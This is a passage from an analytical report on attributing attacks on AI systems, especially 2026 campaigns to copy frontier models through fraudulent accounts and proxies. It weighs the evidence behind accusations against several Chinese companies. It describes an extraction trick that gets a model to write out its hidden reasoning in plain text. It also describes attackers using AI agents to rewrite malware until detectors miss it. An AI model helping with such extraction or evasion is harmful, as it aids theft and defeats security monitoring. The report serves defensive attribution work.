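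This is part of what SHERLOC calls the attacker's knowledge. The lender might learn from it whether the attacker had practised on a common public model or on one much closer to its own. The latter would be a reason to look for a leak.

### When the tool is not on the list

These classifiers choose from a fixed list. If an attacker uses a tool that isn't on it, a classifier without an "unknown" option must give a wrong answer. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, included no such option and acknowledged that nobody can train a system on every possible attack. Nicholson and Emanuele also left unknown attacks to later work.

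Attacks made with unfamiliar tools can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time about the tools it knows, but 30% of real attacks come from other tools. It will name the right tool in only 66.5% of real attacks (0.95 × 0.7), and its laboratory accuracy will not reflect this drop.

Some knowledge does carry over between similar tools. Yao and colleagues found that their network performed better on an unfamiliar attack if it resembled one from the training data, and that training on several types helped with every attack except Square. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, could estimate settings that were not in their classifier's training data, but only if they lay between settings that were.

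A classifier can learn to recognise a new tool from a few captured examples, but not very accurately. The method in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2021) used 25 examples of each of eight attacks. It identified the correct attack a little over 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Methods for detecting attacks extend to new tools much more easily than methods for identifying the tool used. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM was right 99.8% of the time, on average, about other attacks of the same general kind. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) reports that its method for recovering the alteration to an image also works on unseen attacks. A likely reason for the difference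 is that detectors can rely on features that many attacks share, whereas identifying a tool requires features specific to that tool.

Adding an "unknown" option helps, but probably not against modified tools. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) studied the related problem of identifying which AI model generated a picture. Its classifier identified 17 known generators with 95.8% accuracy and was usually less confident about pictures from ten unknown ones. The exceptions were retrained versions of known generators, which it confidently mistook for closely related models. An attacker who slightly modifies a public attack program might cause the same mistake.

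### Why a tool does not identify its user

Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use whatever is most convenient, such as TextAttack and OpenAttack, two free collections of attack programs. Recognition is practical because researchers can use the same programs to generate training examples, but the result is much less useful for attribution because anyone can download them.

A tool is stronger evidence against a suspect when fewer other people would have used it. As with flagged accounts, an investigator can multiply the odds of guilt by a ratio, here the chance that the suspect would use the tool divided by the chance that another attacker would.

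Suppose a bank has 20 equally likely suspects, so the odds that any one of them is guilty are 1 to 19. One suspect always uses a certain public tool, which 60% of other attackers also use. Finding that tool in an attack multiplies the odds of this suspect's guilt by about 1.7, which raises the probability from 5% to 8%. Suppose instead that the suspect wrote a private tool and uses it half the time, and only one other attacker in 1,000 has a copy. Finding it multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the probability to about 96%. But a classifier is least likely to have a private tool on its list, and the calculation fails if the suspect has sold the tool or lost control of it.

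An attacker's usual settings for a public tool might be more personal than the tool itself, but they are also harder to recognise. When Dotter and colleagues tried to distinguish three settings of DeepFool on CIFAR-10 images, their classifier was right 28% to 36% of the time, about the same as guessing. In Nicholson and Emanuele's work, accuracy with JPEG estimates fell from 85% to 72% when they added four more similar settings of one attack.

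None of these studies tested whether recognising the tool used in an attack helped anyone find the attacker. They also concern carefully calculated alterations, which real attackers seem to use much less often than stolen passwords or simple image edits. Some attacks, such as copying a language model through its ordinary interface, leave no altered pixels to examine.

### Skill as a clue

Skill has never been reliable evidence of an attacker's identity, though investigators of ordinary computer break-ins have often treated it that way. An operation with custom software and many simultaneous victims suggested a government to them, since few others could afford the staff. Dotter and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Guitton and Korzak, who argued that a sophisticated attack doesn't necessarily point to a particular kind of attacker.

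AI has weakened the inference much further. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It based this on cases in which attackers had used Claude against ordinary computer systems. The lone activist with stolen keys, several financially motivated criminals and a suspected state espionage group had each attacked many victims. Anthropic said such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

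The criminals' speed shows that the amount of work in an attack now reveals little about the size of the group behind it. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

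The methods have also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised AI agents to carry out attacks largely on their own. By September 2026, the company had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. PentAGI, a publicly available framework for offensive agents, offers much of the same structure to anyone who downloads it.

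AI can remove more specific clues too. Investigators often link break-ins by finding the same malicious software in each. The suspected espionage group used agents to check whether security products could detect its software and to rewrite it until they couldn't. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, an article from the security company Conscia, suggests that unrelated attackers who use the same agent may also leave similar traces, because the agent makes the same choices for all of them. An attacker could also tell an agent to imitate another group's habits.

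Anthropic drew its conclusion from cases it noticed among its own users, so it can't establish how common such operations are. But even a few cases make it unsafe to assume that a sophisticated attack came from a government team, because one person with stolen keys may now be able to do work that once required such a team.

### The mistakes that remain

Attackers who use AI to work more skillfully can still be careless. The French-speaking operator who searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys ran an efficient automated system, but exposed the address of one of its servers and several access tokens for Telegram bots. The settings for the operator's proxy, a server meant to hide where traffic came from, contained its login details. The operator also uploaded material to a public text-sharing site from inside a victim's network. Anthropic connected the activity to three aliases.

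These mistakes are more useful to investigators than a measure of the attacker's skill because they point to particular accounts. Thousands of people can run the same agent, but a Telegram token belongs to one bot, and a rented server has one customer at a time. Investigators can ask Telegram or the hosting company for records.

The choice of targets can also suggest who is behind an attack, since somebody still has to decide what is worth stealing. The suspected espionage group targeted Ukrainian officials, European governments and makers of military drones. Anthropic considered these targets and the group's methods consistent with Russian state espionage. It also noted that one operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". Its findings fitted public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. Targets are weaker evidence than an exposed account,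 because a criminal who hoped to sell secrets to Russia might choose the same ones.

Published cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are, because attackers who make no mistakes are less likely to appear in a report. An attacker can also plant a false alias or route traffic through somebody else's server. Investigators therefore need to check an exposed address or token against account and payment records before they treat its apparent owner as the attacker.

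## From linked accounts to a named organisation

A reused payment card or an exposed server can lead investigators to a person or a reseller. To accuse an organisation, they also have to show that the person worked for it and that the organisation was responsible for the activity. The model-copying cases of 2026 are the best public examples of this step, because American companies and agencies named the Chinese companies they accused and sometimes explained how they identified them.

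### Three levels of attribution

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that investigators either solve an attack or fail to. They describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, which ends in a judgement held with more or less confidence. The work takes place on three levels:

| Level | General question | Question in a copying case |
|---|---|---|
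| Tactical | How did the attack work? | Which prompts drew out the model's reasoning, and which accounts sent them? |
| Operational | How was the attack organised, and what kind of attacker was it? | How did the accounts, proxy services and training software fit together? |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Which company ordered the copying, and did its government know? |

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it. A provider may have logged the full text of a million requests and still not know who approved them. Investigators can also start with a suspicion about a particular country or company and use it to guide the technical search. This can save time, but it makes them more likely to notice evidence that fits their suspect, so they need to test other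 explanations.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly confidence can fall. Suppose a provider is 95% sure that one operator controls a group of accounts. If that is right, it is 90% sure that the operator works for a certain company. If that is also right, it is 80% sure that the company's managers approved the work, and if they did, 60% sure that the government knew. The provider is then only about 41% sure that all four claims are true.

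| Claim | Calculation | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| One operator controls the accounts | 0.95 | 95% |
| The operator works for the company | 0.95 × 0.9 | 86% |
| Managers approved the work | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 68% |
| The government knew | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 41% |

The provider has good reason to ban the accounts, but its full story is more likely to be wrong than right. One piece of evidence can change several of these figures at once. For example, an internal memo in which a manager orders the copying would nearly settle the first three claims.

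### The February accusations

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". The evidence was network addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

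| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic did not publish the metadata or describe what it contained, so outsiders can't tell how strong this evidence was. Software can send a user name, a device name or the path of a project folder without the user noticing, so an employee could easily reveal their identity. But anyone can copy details from a public profile. A matching surname would be weak evidence, whereas a device name, working hours and a project that all fitted one researcher would be hard to explain any other way.

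Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which strengthens the timing evidence against MiniMax. An investigator who looks back over a year of releases can usually find one that fits, but can't pick out a release that hasn't happened yet. Still, several companies may be preparing models at the same time. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests an attentive operator but is weak evidence of who the operator was, since ordinary customers also try new models on the first day.

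The subject of the requests can also narrow the list of possible organisations. Some of the DeepSeek accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to avoid these topics. Such answers would be useful to a developer serving the Chinese market, but China has many developers, so the requests alone don't identify which one sent them.

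Evidence from a second provider could be very valuable because it would come from different logs. According to Just Security, an American online journal, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to US models. Lawfare reports that Google also disclosed an attack in February, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Agreement between companies adds less if they did not reach their conclusions separately. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, and if one provider finds a suspect by searching for addresses on another's list, the two findings rest partly on the same evidence.

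### Two counts for Alibaba

In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against its models, involving 28.8 million exchanges (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, Anthropic put the figure at over 151 million.

| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
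| Exchanges | 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | 640,000 | About 1.6 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | Over 25,000 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |

The two periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the counts would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic did not explain the difference between them. One likely reason is that the campaign may have grown. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is plausible because traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. It would also mean that Alibaba's operators continued at high volume after Anthropic publicly accused the company.

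Anthropic may also have found more of the campaign later, including accounts that had been active before June. If its investigators had at first known about only one of the operators' two main pools of accounts, they would have undercounted. The account figures can't show whether this happened, because the September report gives a size for only one pool.

Either way, each total depends on which accounts and requests Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba at the time.

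Large numbers can also make a case look stronger than it is. The head of a security company told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that with this much traffic "the goal was clearly replication". But a busy proxy service with thousands of ordinary customers could produce the same volume. The fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning is much better evidence of copying, because few of those customers would have wanted that prompt.

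### What the operators told the model

Anthropic's September report accused six other Chinese companies. It again expressed high confidence, and described what each company had done in much more detail than in February:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers |
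| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |
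| MiniMax | No figure | | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

Much of this detail concerns events outside Anthropic's systems, such as how a company processed the answers. Anthropic could know about them because the people it accuses also used Claude for their daily work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for model development, and SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs. Such conversations can contain project names, file paths and unpublished code. Investigators of ordinary break-ins seldom have similar evidence, because intruders don't usually rely on the victim's services for their own work.

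Conversations can even identify a customer who goes through a reseller. Anthropic describes an account with a randomly generated e-mail address that relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account details identified only the reseller, but the application was for work at a state-associated laboratory.

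The claims that companies forwarded their own customers' requests matter at the strategic level because redirecting a company's live traffic normally requires control of its servers, whereas a researcher can secretly buy a few Claude accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's system searched incoming requests for certain text, tagged customers who used tools such as Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Claude. If this is accurate, DeepSeek's management is unlikely to have missed it for long.

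Somebody between the customer and the company may instead have switched the models. Many of the forwarded conversations came through aggregators, also called routing services. A dishonest aggregator could send requests to Claude and label the answers "Kimi". However, Claude is expensive, and Uren reports that resellers cheat the other way, by charging for a top model and supplying a cheaper one. An aggregator would have little reason to substitute Claude unless it used stolen keys or wanted to collect Claude's answers itself.

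Anthropic could test the claim directly by sending Moonshot's own service a request containing a unique made-up phrase, then searching Claude's logs for it. If the phrase arrived within seconds, and did so repeatedly when Anthropic bypassed the routers, Moonshot would find this very hard to explain. Anthropic has not said whether it has run this test.

Forwarding can also lead investigators to blame the wrong people. One batch of requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. An investigator who saw only Claude's logs might have concluded that someone working with Russian defence data had evaded Anthropic's regional ban. According to Anthropic, the person was using DeepSeek, which had forwarded the requests to Claude.

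### The government's accusations

The US government made its accusations more specific over several months. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns in a White House memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios said these campaigns let foreign actors release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, officials accused Moonshot of using American models to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

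In advisory AA26-251A, published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report, which also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies list which American models each company copied, but these lists contain errors.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Several of the models on the list did not exist during that period:

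| Model on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Came out after the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Came out after the stated period |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Came out after the stated period |

DeepSeek released updated versions of both models under the same names, including an R1 in May 2025 and several versions of V3 later that year. The agencies may have meant these versions and given the wrong end date. That would explain most of the list, although GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after even the updated R1. The passage on MiniMax has a similar problem, since it lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for M2, which came out in October.

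The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use and modify. Training on its outputs is quite different from opening thousands of false accounts, and the agencies should have distinguished between the two.

The section on DeepSeek doesn't explain how the agencies linked any requests to the company, so readers have to trust that the agencies were careful. Their mistakes about timing are a reason to trust them less. These mistakes don't show that the accused companies are innocent, because an agency can be careless about dates and still correctly identify who copied a model.

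The claim about Kimi K3 also does not fit well with the account from Anthropic, which made Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic says that Moonshot's campaign was aimed mostly at its Opus models, and that only one distillation case in its report involved Fable, apparently Zhipu's abandoned attempt.

The dates also leave little time for copying. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore customers' access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls on it, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. The claim could still be true, because Fable had been available before the controls and a company can add copied data late in training. The agencies may also have evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

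The agencies' most far-reaching claim is that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the standards of the US intelligence community, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, so if the agencies used the word in that sense, they accept a 20% to 45% chance of being wrong. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction, because officials could have learned of the copying from the companies, the press or Anthropic's announcements without having ordered, paid for or encouraged it.

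Uren describes a range of possible relationships between a government and an attacker, from direct orders, through encouragement or deliberate tolerance, to no contact at all. Uren's example is the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. A group whose name combined those of three gangs of young hackers claimed responsibility and posted screenshots as proof, so people assumed that Western teenagers had done it. The New York Times later reported that investigators blamed Russian hackers, and suggested that the Russian government might have directed them, partly because there was no ransom note and the software was sophisticated. Uren doubts that the government was involved, and these signs would fit several of the relationships in the range.

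The agencies also claim in the advisory that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The volume alone doesn't support this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would have been less than 0.1% of its training data. Copied reasoning can have a disproportionate effect, because developers use it in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model a lot. But to show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to know how good the models would have been without it.

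### OpenAI's narrower claim

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". It was more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible. Johnson reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. The 15,000 suspicious users OpenAI counted therefore can't all be attributed to Moonshot.

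Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported the same day that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. The article turned a claim about certain people and part of the traffic into one about a company and, by implication, the whole campaign.

Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for its attribution. When asked for more, the company said it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The concern is reasonable, because an operator who learns which detail exposed the accounts can remove it next time. Rid and Buchanan also note that attackers may change their tactics after a public accusation. But a company with weak evidence could give the same explanation, so it can't make the claim more credible.

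The method of the attack does little to identify Moonshot, because at least three groups knew of it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both did this to Claude, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

OpenAI's finding still supports Anthropic's, because two competitors with separate logs accused people connected with the same company of using the same trick in the same month. The strength of that support again depends on how OpenAI found the core cluster. The agreement is strong evidence if OpenAI started from its own payment or network records, but much weaker if it looked for Moonshot because Anthropic and the White House had already named the company.

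### What the accused have said

The most detailed replies have come from the Chinese government. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the accusations in July.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence or a legal basis. It argued that Chinese models come out so soon after American ones, and sometimes perform so well, that copying can't be the explanation. A short gap limits how much a company can copy, but it doesn't rule copying out. Anthropic's account of MiniMax describes an operator who started collecting answers from a new model within a day.

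The statement also claimed that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, comments that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be odd for someone confident in the denial to defend themselves by saying the practice is widespread.

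In response to the September advisory, the Foreign Ministry called on Washington to stop what it called unfounded accusations and smears. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies use it on Chinese models. It also accused the US government of tying the interests of certain companies to national security, and described those companies' broad geographic restrictions as unfair contract terms.

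The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique and that the agencies published little evidence. Its comparison with American companies is weaker. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and invite others to use them, while Anthropic forbids companies in China to use Claude. People can object to that ban, as the ministry does, but breaking it through false accounts is different from downloading a free model. The ministry's statement doesn't mention false identities, stolen cards or proxy services. These are the most serious parts of the accusation, and if the companies didn't use such methods, these parts are also the easiest for them to rebut with evidence.

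### Other explanations for the same traffic

A provider that sees suspicious requests arrive from a company's people or systems still has to consider how else they could have got there.

**Shared proxy services.** According to Uren, the customers of China's grey market for American models include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. A DeepSeek researcher who uses a proxy service for help with a hobby project leaves DeepSeek-related metadata in the same pool of accounts as someone else's copying campaign. To link the researcher to the campaign, investigators need to show that the researcher's requests were part of it.

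The company that benefits from a model's answers may not be the one that queried it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations that other people had had with Claude through applications or routing services, which recorded and sold them. Analysing accounts would not have led investigators to SenseTime, because its own accounts did not generate those conversations. Conversely, if a new model writes remarkably like Claude, investigators might accuse its developer of running false accounts when it had only bought transcripts, which may well be wrong in itself.

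**Shell companies.** Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training. An ordinary reseller might offer the same selection, though, because people in China can buy Chinese models without a proxy. The case therefore depends on whether MiniMax owns the company. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for this, but company registers, bank records or former employees could confirm or refute the ownership.

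**Stolen accounts and false flags.** The registered owner of an account may be the victim of a stolen key, or someone whom agents recruited to pass identity checks in person. Uren says agents recruit people in low-income countries for this. An attacker may also deliberately leave evidence against somebody else, known as a false flag. This is harder to rule out because some of the published evidence involves public information. For example, a rival could easily put a well-known Moonshot scientist's name in its request metadata.

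But to imitate Moonshot convincingly, the rival would need to copy its working habits for months, use code that looked like Moonshot's, send real questions from Moonshot's customers and pay for millions of exchanges. If Anthropic's description of the largest campaigns is accurate, a false flag is very unlikely in those cases, though it is a serious possibility for a small campaign identified by one or two details.

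**Employees acting alone.** Metadata that leads to a researcher shows, at best, that the researcher sent the requests. Cost can help distinguish a private initiative from a company project. Suppose an exchange costs five US cents at the official price. Uren reports that proxy services charge 70% to 90% less. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would then have cost between $750 and $2,250, which a few researchers could have paid themselves without seeking approval. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have cost roughly $760,000 to $2.3 million. Someone with a budget must have approved that spending, unless the operators used stolen cards and keys.

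The February case against DeepSeek was therefore good evidence about some of its researchers but weaker evidence about the company. If the later claim that DeepSeek's own service forwarded customers' requests is true, the evidence about the company is much stronger.

### An accuser with a stake in the result

Anthropic benefits from these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, several of which offer their models free or at a low price. It has also long supported export controls on advanced chips, and wrote in February that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale" for them. It argued that people who don't know about the attacks wrongly take China's rapid progress as evidence that the controls have failed. In the June letter, it urged lawmakers to penalise Chinese laboratories for bad behaviour and said the copying turned American investment into a "massive subsidy" for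 geopolitical competitors.

Anthropic also has reasons to be careful. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and could afford a long lawsuit over a false accusation. The reports are also embarrassing, because they show that operators got more than 151 million exchanges out of a company that promotes itself as safety-focused. Some of Anthropic's wording is suitably cautious. It says that Xiaomi "may" have offered a free trial to collect conversations, and that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

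Only Anthropic has the full text of the requests, the account details and the history of each account, so ignoring evidence from interested parties would mean ignoring nearly all of it. But Anthropic's logs mostly record what arrived at its servers. Claims about who approved a project, or how much it improved a Chinese model, depend on inference or on what the operators happened to reveal. Anthropic's investigators also decide which accounts to group together, and nobody outside the company has published a check of their work.

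The public evidence makes it very likely that people in China copied Claude on a large scale, and likely that staff at several of the named companies took part. The case that the companies themselves were responsible is strongest for Moonshot, because OpenAI also linked some of its own attackers to the company, and for Alibaba, because of the campaign's size and cost. The case is weaker for MiniMax's shell company, because Anthropic asserts who owns it but does not show this. The claim that the Chinese government knew is plausible but has the least published support.

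Both sides could do more to settle the question without revealing their methods to the public. Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine a sample of its logs in confidence, including accounts it considered but left out. The accused companies also have evidence. Moonshot should have server records of which model answered each customer during the ten days when Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. If Kimi answered every customer, an auditor with access to those records could confirm it fairly quickly.

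## What organisations and governments do once they suspect someone

A provider can block a suspicious request within a second, without knowing who sent it. Before it publicly accuses a company, it has to establish who controlled the accounts and who gave the orders, which may take months. The certainty it needs depends on the claim and on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Matching the response to the evidence

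| Response | What has to be true | Certainty needed | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | The request is part of an attack | Low | One customer loses one answer |
| Ban an account | The account broke the provider's rules | Moderate, if the customer can appeal | One customer loses the service |
| Ban a group of accounts | One operator controls them all | High | A whole company may lose the service |
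| Warn other providers | The addresses, cards or prompts came from an attack | Moderate, if the warning says how sure the sender is | Several providers may refuse an honest customer |
| Name a company in public | The company was responsible | High | The company loses business and the accuser loses credibility |
| Sue | The defendant broke a contract or a law | More likely than not | An innocent defendant pays damages |
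| Prosecute | A particular person committed a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | An innocent person may go to prison |
| Restrict exports to a company | The company threatens national interests | Reasonable cause to believe it | The company loses American suppliers |

The last three rows give American legal standards, and the others are rough judgements. Heavier measures don't always require stronger evidence. The US Commerce Department keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, and exporters need a licence to supply any company on it. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. So the government can cut a company off from American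 chips on weaker evidence than a court would need to award damages for breach of contract.

Most victims can stop well before they reach a name. A bank whose key has leaked can revoke the key, whoever stole it.

### Banning an organisation's accounts together

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so that it can act against all of them more effectively. If a provider bans one account, the operator can compare it with the surviving ones and work out what gave it away. Banning thousands at once gives the operator fewer clues and interrupts its work. Investigators who know the organisation's habits may also recognise its next accounts sooner.

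The policy has exceptions, because Anthropic's general checks for abuse often catch proxy accounts before anyone has worked out whose requests they carry.

Waiting for an attribution has a cost, because the copying continues in the meantime. At the average rate of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, ten extra days would let through about 16 million exchanges. Waiting also makes each fraudulent account better value. Suppose a ready-made account costs $20 and makes 860 exchanges a day, the average at that campaign's peak:

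| Time until the ban | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 860 | 2.3 cents |
| 7 days | 6,020 | 0.33 cents |
| 30 days | 25,800 | 0.08 cents |

If the official price of an exchange is five cents, a proxy service that charges 70% to 90% less charges 0.5 to 1.5 cents. At those prices, the service would lose money on every exchange if its accounts lasted one day, but replacing them would add little to its costs if they lasted a month. A provider that delays a ban to finish an attribution therefore has to gain enough from acting on all the accounts together to make up for the delay.

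The results so far are mixed. After Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic may not have found the second pool by then, or may not have linked it to Alibaba, perhaps because the accounts were idle and had no traffic to link. In any of these cases, identifying Alibaba did not reveal all its accounts. Anthropic hasn't said how far the traffic fell after the ban or for how long, so outsiders can't tell how much copying the ban prevented.

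Anthropic's experience with Zhipu suggests that fixing a weakness can work better than a ban. Zhipu ran one extraction campaign through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days, and a proxy service with 20,000 accounts could easily replace that many. The safeguards that made Zhipu give up on Claude Fable would also have worked against an unknown attacker.

But Zhipu then turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. It had another American company's best model solve hacking exercises, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. So although Anthropic had protected its newest model, Zhipu was using an older Anthropic model to help copy a competitor's. The safeguards' overall effect depends on how much worse the substitutes were, which Anthropic can't measure from its own records.

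### Warning other providers

Providers can warn each other about attackers who move between them. The largest American developers can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

A warning can be useful without naming anyone. After Anthropic stopped a Chinese studio that ran AI personas on dating apps, it published the studio's web domains, a network address and the technical names of two apps. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews, and alerted the other AI developers whose models the studio had used. Anyone could then block the address without first deciding whether Anthropic was right about the studio.

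Shared lists also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's network address, the university could lose access to several services at once and not know which company to complain to. Providers can limit this harm by stating how sure they are of each entry, giving it an expiry date and checking their own records before they act on someone else's.

Antitrust law creates a further difficulty, because competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may be running an illegal boycott. AI companies are also unsure how much they may share about copying. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. That description fits a list of malicious addresses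 much better than a list of paying customers who might be building a rival model. A joint decision to exclude those customers would be riskier than sharing the list.

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* lists three commitments from the White House's April 2026 memorandum: to share information with American AI companies about foreign copying campaigns, to help the companies coordinate against them, and to develop best practices with industry. The administration also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren objected that the government had committed only to exploring such measures.

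In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI told companies what to look for and how to respond, which partly fulfilled the first and third commitments. The second is harder for the White House to fulfil alone because a memorandum can't change antitrust law. Companies that want certainty need new guidance from the regulators or an exemption from Congress.

### Going to court

No American provider appears to have sued any of the Chinese companies it accuses of copying. A provider could sue a company for breaking the provider's terms of service, but it would have to show that the company was behind the accounts used for the copying. The defendant's lawyers could then demand to see the logs and detection methods, which providers work hard to keep secret. Even a provider that won might struggle to collect damages from a company with no property in the United States.

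A lawsuit can also help identify the attacker. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used stolen customer keys to access its AI services and sold that access. A court let the company seize a website the group relied on, and two months later Microsoft named four of the people it believed responsible. This approach works best when the group uses servers, domains or payment companies within the court's jurisdiction.

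Prosecutors face a higher standard of proof and need a particular person to charge. Just Security describes two possible charges, theft of trade secrets and unauthorised access to a computer. The second may fit better, because the copiers used false credentials to get round restrictions. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, since the provider sends them to every customer who asks. Prosecutors would also find it hard to bring anyone in China to trial.

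### What Washington has done so far

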